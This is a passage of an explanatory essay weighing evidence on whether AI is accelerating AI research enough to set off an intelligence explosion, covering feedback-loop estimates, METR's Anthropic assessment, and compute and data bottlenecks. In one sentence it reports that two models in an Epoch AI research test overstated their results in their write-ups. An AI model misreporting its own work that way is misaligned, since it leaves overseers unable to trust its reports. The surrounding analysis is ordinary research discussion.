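A bolder reply is that AI will remove the shortages. Robots that could make chips could also build power stations, mines and more robots, so industry would expand without waiting for human workers. The supply of resources would then grow exponentially along with the consumption Hawkins describes, at least until the planet's energy and materials ran short. Energy need not limit this growth at first, since a solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

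How fast such an economy could grow depends on how long it takes to build a copy of itself. If a complete set of robots, mines, power stations and chip factories can produce a second set in three years, industry doubles every three years. That is 26 per cent growth a year, and a thousandfold expansion takes 30 years. If copying takes one year, the same expansion takes ten. To keep AI compute growing at its present 3.3-fold a year by copying alone, without better chips, the whole set would have to copy itself every seven months, which is far less time than any existing chip factory took to build.

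So the reply assumes that building times will collapse, not just that labour will become plentiful. Some of the delay would probably disappear, since robots can work through the night and AI could plan a site so that crews never wait for parts. TSMC needed two years to build in Taiwan and more than four in Arizona, which shows how much depends on organisation and experience. Physics also allows very fast copying, since some algae double in a day, but nobody knows how to grow a chip factory that way.

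Other delays would remain even if there were enough workers. Concrete, as Sardari points out, sets only as fast as its chemistry allows, and engineers have to stress physical metal to learn how it fatigues. Sandberg (2018) notes that a speedup is always relative to something else. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a factory that takes three years to build would seem to take three thousand. The AI could design a better factory in that time, but it couldn't start building it until the first was finished.

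Existing factories also have to make the first generation of robots, at their current pace, and the robots will need sites to build on. A county that refuses a data centre because of the noise may still refuse it even if robots could build it in a month.

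## Does AI speed up AI research enough to feed on itself?

Naam and many other critics accept that AI already helps to build better AI, but they dispute how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next. People used to argue about this mostly from the history of chips, crops and chess programs. In 2026 several groups tried to measure this effect in AI research itself, although AI companies hold the best data and keep most of it secret.

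### A condition with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI, from more capable AI to more research, and from more research back to better algorithms. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. Progress can then speed up by itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

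All three factors are elasticities, and their product exceeds one exactly when E in the growth equation does.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the returns are about 1.

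Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which ten times more training compute adds about 15 points. Assuming that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds just as much, 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points. Because they define capability as the exponential of the index, this counts as a response of 6.5 in the formula.

Nobody has properly measured how research effort responds to capability, but we can calculate how strong the response would have to be for AI progress to feed on itself. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

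A simple argument gives the same number. A company needs about 15 per cent more efficiency to gain one ECI point. With returns of 1, it then needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep up its old pace, because it has used up some of the easier discoveries. If the extra point adds that much effort, the pace holds without new staff or chips, and if it adds more, progress accelerates.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

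Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview said that staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

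### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff about Claude Opus 4.6 for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

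Even an accurate figure would measure the speedup in researchers' work rather than in research as a whole. Experiments take computing power as well as labour, so a researcher who writes code four times faster still has to wait for results. If labour and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort.

The result depends heavily on which uplift one believes:

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
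|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | already strong enough |

The top two rows match the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Naam concluded in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the three-factor model, that would mean research effort rose only 1.3- to 1.6-fold in total over the 16 points. Naam could therefore agree with Cunningham and colleagues on how the loop works. The programmers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true gain was about 2.8-fold, and the loop would have to be 2.4 times stronger, well short of Naam's range. If labour and experiments also matter equally, research effort rose only about 1.7-fold,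 and the loop would have to be nearly 5 times stronger, close to the bottom of that range.

### Why the response seems to be rising

An average over 16 points can hide differences between them. Cunningham and colleagues think later points have been worth more than earlier ones, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that can't write working code contributes almost nothing to research, even if it is much better than its predecessor.

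They cite several signs of this, including OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also compared how well its models and its researchers chose the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. If later points are worth more, the loop may already be stronger than 0.56 for the newest models, even if the average is lower.

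### What the balanced-growth assumption hides

The estimate that returns are about 1 is no firmer. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the returns only on a "balanced growth path", where efficiency grows at a constant rate. In general,

change in efficiency's growth rate = a × growth of research effort − b × growth of efficiency

where a measures how strongly discovery responds to effort, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the returns to research are a ÷ b. If efficiency grows steadily, the left side is zero and the ratio of the two growth rates equals a ÷ b. If research effort has just jumped, efficiency hasn't yet caught up, and the ratio comes out too low.

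OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that such a jump is under way. If research effort now grew ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the ratio would drop to a half, even though the returns hadn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by using growth rates from before the jump, but they then have to assume that the returns are still the same.

Estimates of how fast efficiency grows also vary widely. For the most advanced models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from about 2.5-fold a year for pre-training alone to tenfold for all stages of training together. If research effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold rise would make the returns about 0.8, and each ECI point would have to add 18 per cent to research effort. A tenfold rise would make the returns 2.1 and lower the requirement to 7 per cent, so even the 9 per cent derived from the staff survey would be enough.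 However, the tenfold estimate dates from 2026, when research effort was probably growing more than threefold a year. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is still too weak, but changing one input could reverse that conclusion.

### Eth and Davidson's question

In 2025, Eth and Davidson reviewed estimates of the returns to software research and concluded that the returns may well exceed 1. In a companion study, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their central value is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, yet Eth and Davidson are much more open to an explosion.

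Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI does all the research. If efficiency then doubled, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. The other two factors would multiply to one, so the only remaining condition would be that returns exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about the current loop, in which people still do much of the work and a better model raises research effort by less.

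Another formula from Cunningham and colleagues connects the two answers. They suggest that the response of research effort to capability equals

γ × S

Here S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a gain in their quality is worth compared with a gain in their numbers. Older studies put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If companies spent their whole research budget on running AI researchers, S would be 1 and the product of the last two factors would be between 1 and 2, which roughly agrees with Eth and Davidson's assumption.

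If S were 20 per cent, the response would be only 0.03 to 0.06, well below the 0.15 needed. At the top value of γ, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach 0.15. At the bottom value, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the present share. Under this formula, even full automation of the labour might not be enough, because experiments would still take much of the money.

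### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public.

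METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

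METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more when progress first accelerated in late 2025. There is a precedent for such factors in an earlier acceleration, which apparently came with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

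Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for the feedback loop.

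There is some reason to trust the finding, because neither METR's staff nor other forecasters had expected it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 about a larger change, a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent.

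Anthropic's estimate was also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

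1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and after months at the faster pace the easier ones have gone, so the necessary speed-up is now perhaps tenfold.

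Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. The rough agreement with the tenfold estimate is encouraging but weak support, because the twelvefold figure is another self-report and Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain.

### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research, and feedback well below the threshold for compounding could also double the pace of research.

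Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5. Each unit of progress from new staff and chips then makes AI enough better at research to yield another half unit, which yields a quarter, and so on. The series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2, so progress settles at twice its old pace and stays there as long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. If that growth stops, progress fades. At a strength of S, the pace is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − S), so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths from about 0.2 to 0.7, even if AI caused the whole acceleration.

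Cotra's figures fit this reading. If labour and experiments matter equally, a tenfold gain in labour raises research effort only 3.2-fold. A rise of that size over 16 ECI points gives a strength of 0.47, or slightly less if Anthropic's internal models score higher than Opus 4.8.

The loop could still be above the threshold, because the arithmetic holds only if progress has already settled at its new pace. A loop stronger than 1 would also reach double the old pace at some point as it accelerated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the pace reaches three or four times the old rate in 2027 while staff and chips grow no faster, the case for a weak loop will be hard to defend.

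### Longer tasks and AI-led research

METR's time horizons show a similar change of pace. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method until mid-2026. The method used more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR timed skilled contractors on most of them. Each model then tried every task six times. METR fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and read the horizon off the curve.

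A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day. The contractors come to each task without background knowledge, like new recruits, so an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

By 2026 models were becoming too capable for these tasks to measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks in November. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the pace has roughly doubled on this measure too. The figures don't show what caused the increase, and much of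 the gain comes from training on similar tasks with checkable results.

Anthropic tries to measure the automation of research directly. Its figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 relies on ratings from its own models, so the rising trend is more trustworthy than the figure itself.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolates this trend to Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how strong the feedback loop is. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The 26 per cent figure understates AI's contribution in one way, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, and overstates it in another, because some of what AI does is work nobody would otherwise have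 bothered to do.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

When AI does a whole research project on its own, the results are much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

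*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), the study of unpublished research questions that Salvaggio described, suggests the same thing. But it covered only two questions, and the authors who rejected both results may judge work on their own subject harshly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement on its own with TASTE, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 45 and 55 per cent, so 60 is only slightly better than chance. In a rerun in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. These models were better than their predecessors at most other things, which suggests that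 this kind of judgement doesn't simply improve with general ability.

METR's November update found the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

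These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because people there still choose the direction while AI does much of the coding and experimenting. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some kinds of judgement are also easier for AI than others. Mythos Preview's 64 per cent success rate came from choosing the next step in a project already under way, which is easier than choosing between whole projects.

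This division of labour limits how much AI can speed up research. If choosing and judging used to take a tenth of researchers' time, and AI made everything else instantaneous, their work could go at most ten times faster. Cotra's estimate of the gain in labour is already about that large. If AI's judgement stays poor, the response of research effort to capability may therefore rise for a while and then fall, and the acceleration would be temporary. If its judgement improves, even late and suddenly, this limit disappears. The tests show that full automation had not arrived by late 2026, but each measures AI's abilities at only one point in time, so they give little idea of how long it will take.

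### Measurements that would settle it

Most of the missing numbers could be collected, and Cunningham and colleagues list the ones they want. A good start would be a trial that randomly assigns research teams either the newest model or the previous one and compares how much they achieve. Most existing studies compare AI with no AI, which shows how useful AI is but not how much one more ECI point adds. If the newer model is two points better, the teams using it would have to get about 30 per cent more research done to meet the condition. Only a large company could run such a trial, and it would have to judge results by their value rather than by lines of code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a far larger change than METR found in the pace of progress.

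Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, along with the training compute of their recent models. The budget shares would give S in the formula above, and the compute figures would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them. An outside body could publish such figures as rough averages across companies, which would help competitors less.

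Liu and colleagues separate an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. This suggests another experiment, in which several generations of models get the same weak starting system, budget and time, and researchers measure how much each model improves the system. If the gains grow from one generation to the next by more than enough to offset the rising difficulty of later improvements, the loop is strong enough to feed on itself, at least on tasks of that size.

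The easiest measurement on Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. If extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute, a lack of compute would soon limit even a perfect AI researcher.

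## Can better ideas make up for a shortage of computing power and data?

Even a perfect AI researcher would have to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which changes will improve a model, so they try each one on a small model and, if it works, test it on larger ones. Each test uses chips, which companies may not be able to buy fast enough.

Most research compute goes on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 per cent going on the final training runs of the models it announced. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI generates) and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese companies,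 with final runs taking about 12 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024, because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* put its research compute spending at a projected $9 billion for 2025.

A company might spend this much on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because compute has become cheap compared with researchers. A shortage of chips would hold back an artificial workforce much more in the first case.

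### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. The standard production function combines research labour L, human or artificial, with experimental compute K to give research effort F. With equal weights it is

F = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. If compute stays fixed and labour grows, research effort rises by these factors:

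| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times more labour almost doubles research effort, and no amount of labour could fully double it. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase multiplies research effort by about 30, because good ideas can replace experiments.

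Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software-only explosion. They assume that AI can do all the labour, so that each gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers. The outcome depends on σ and on the returns to research, r:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula is above 1.
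- If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion by itself. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The software-only argument relies on estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which leave out this penalty for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill, who made the estimates, give compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. If σ is 1, labour then has a weight of one-third, which cuts the estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would fade.

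### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If it can't, the company should buy only a little more and spend a growing share of its budget on staff.

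From 27 yearly observations, they found that σ was about 2.6. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. A fixed stock of chips would then not greatly hinder an intelligence explosion.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to their company's largest models, and these have become more expensive. If compute gets ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment a tenth the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about −0.1 when they measured compute in near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from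 zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw compute or experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version based on raw compute. But if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it reversed it.

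Neither estimate is solid. Nobody publishes research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate from 2.6 to 0.9, which is on the other side of the threshold. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

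### Could researchers manage with smaller experiments?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute would probably not stop an explosion until its late stages. He was responding to critics at Epoch AI who had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. That value would cap research effort at about five times its present level.

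Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Studies of them typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of how easily labour and capital can replace each other also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast artificial researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The manufacturing figures also leave out the effect of cleverer workers. In a survey of AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, though this is weak evidence because only eight people were surveyed.

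With abundant labour, researchers could also get more out of each experiment by designing it more carefully, stopping failures early and making all the code run faster. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Over that range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort six- to tenfold, so a bottleneck would barely be noticeable at first. These estimates rest on intuition about researchers that don't yet exist, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up.

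Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that research can be made so orderly. In *State of play of AI progress*, his 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, he describes research as poking around in data and launching large training runs on a hunch. He also thought compute was too scarce for companies to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems doing research. Companies have since become more willing, judging by the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models.

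In a July 2026 test by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a very small language model that is cheap to experiment on. They quickly found some improvements, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly, with each further 1 per cent of speed costing roughly $2,500. The agents' budget covered both their thinking and their experiments, so they seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of computing power. The agents' result comes from a single run, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer.

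Davidson's most important argument is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other. The two-thirds penalty in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would also disappear, since the number of experiments would no longer be fixed.

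This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they need experiments near the frontier, the saving in compute disappears, because the frontier moves up as algorithms improve. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, which is good evidence against a strict need for such experiments. But total compute for experiments rose steeply throughout, so we can't infer that progress would have continued with a fixed amount of compute.

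Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments would be a poor substitute for large ones if they failed to show which ideas work in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found reason to worry about this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while trying to explain an earlier estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues had calculated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They treated these gains as equally large at every scale, because their data showed little sign that the gains grew with compute.

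Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its innovations one at a time with older methods, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them combined, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of about eight.

The researchers then trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to a typical 2023 compute budget gives the early transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

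One other gain grew with scale. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training text, and the usual advice until 2022 put too much into the model. This wasted little of the compute in small training runs but more in large ones, so by 2023 correcting the mistake reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

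This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. If a company trained ever larger transformers without inventing anything, its models would appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the efficiency growth that proponents attribute to discovery may therefore come from buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach showing that efficiency at small scale grows only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, if research effort triples every year, the returns to research are about 0.4, half of what the frontier rate implies.

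Progress could still continue on a fixed stock of chips. A company that bought no more chips after 2026 could use every method that works at the scale it had reached. It would lose only the methods that need a larger scale, and perhaps those whose advantage is too small to notice in a test that uses little compute. The transformer's eightfold gain would be hard to miss in such a test.

The 350-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. More careful tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. Fogelson argues that the main points hold even if the designs differ only modestly in how they scale.

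Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest this was because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that keep getting more out of a fixed amount of compute when they would have several times as much the next year. If compute stopped growing, human or artificial researchers might turn to such methods, as some academic laboratories already do, a shift economists call directed technical change.

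Both explanations fit the history, since compute grew throughout the period. The slow progress at small scale is some evidence against the second, because academics with small budgets had a strong reason to look for methods that needed less compute. But they also had far less money and fewer staff than the companies, so they may not have searched hard enough.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

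Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most software progress might come from better data. It also suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a few methods that work best at large scale. If so, automated researchers could run short of data as well as chips.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. The open model Qwen3 has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes this mainly to Qwen3's training on material close to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

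Millidge expects this to slow progress. He sees the effort companies put into teaching models skills one by one as a sign that the models generalise poorly, a view Patel once held. Covering all human knowledge this way would take a very long time. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes a test in which old and new designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute.

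Patel and Han ran almost exactly this test when they compared training text and model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that they combined seven model recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so better data also helped older designs.

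This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Their largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, and Patel and Han's comparison starts after that change, with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and Han's models were also tiny, and small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to spare for poor data. Much of the work on model design has gone into keeping huge training runs stable, and a test at this scale can't measure that benefit.

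The study partly supports both sides of the dispute about an intelligence explosion. Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could discover many such improvements by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. However, most of the study's collections came from the same archive of web pages. Filtering uses up a finite stock, and Cunningham and colleagues think it may bring only a one-time gain. Patel also credits better ways of generating synthetic data, but his study with Han didn't test whether synthetic data can extend the supply.

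Smaller models also improve through distillation, in which they train on the output of a larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. It could make artificial researchers cheaper to copy, but somebody has to build the better large model first.

### Can money buy the missing data?

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how the two sides disagreed about this in 2026. Davidson expects AI to generate most of the data itself. This already works in mathematics and code, because a model can produce many attempted answers, keep those that pass a check and train on them. He expects automated researchers to then find a learning method that needs far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such methods are possible. Davidson also thinks "the market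 economy will find a way," and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because running a huge computing cluster or a chip factory depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks that AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and that their first attempt would fail. Delays like this could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

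Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, finds that there are already limits to what money can buy. Building environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

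McIntyre knows the work at first hand, but his company sells human expertise and so has reason to stress how scarce it is. His evidence also concerns current methods, whereas Davidson's argument depends on a better one being found. If that happens early, the missing data will matter much less. Reed believes that finding such a method requires the skills for which data is lacking. If so, automated research will stay slow until people have supplied those skills, which would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

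Synthetic data also doesn't solve a shortage of chips. By some guesses, companies use around a fifth of their compute to generate data, so a shortage of compute would cause a shortage of synthetic data.

Nobody has published a good estimate of what it would cost companies to give every major job the training data that mathematics and coding now get. *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this question and asks how fast the cost would fall as AI took over some of the work. It also asks whether models trained on more varied tasks generalise further, in which case companies would never need to cover every job.

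### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and should now run experiments. They mainly propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, and suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost.

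An experiment to estimate σ would have to vary labour by a large factor. With compute fixed and equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Few experiments could detect that difference, and asking managers to imagine twice as many researchers has the same weakness. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2, a difference that would be much easier to detect. Artificial researchers make such a test practical, since a company can run ten times as many without hiring anyone.

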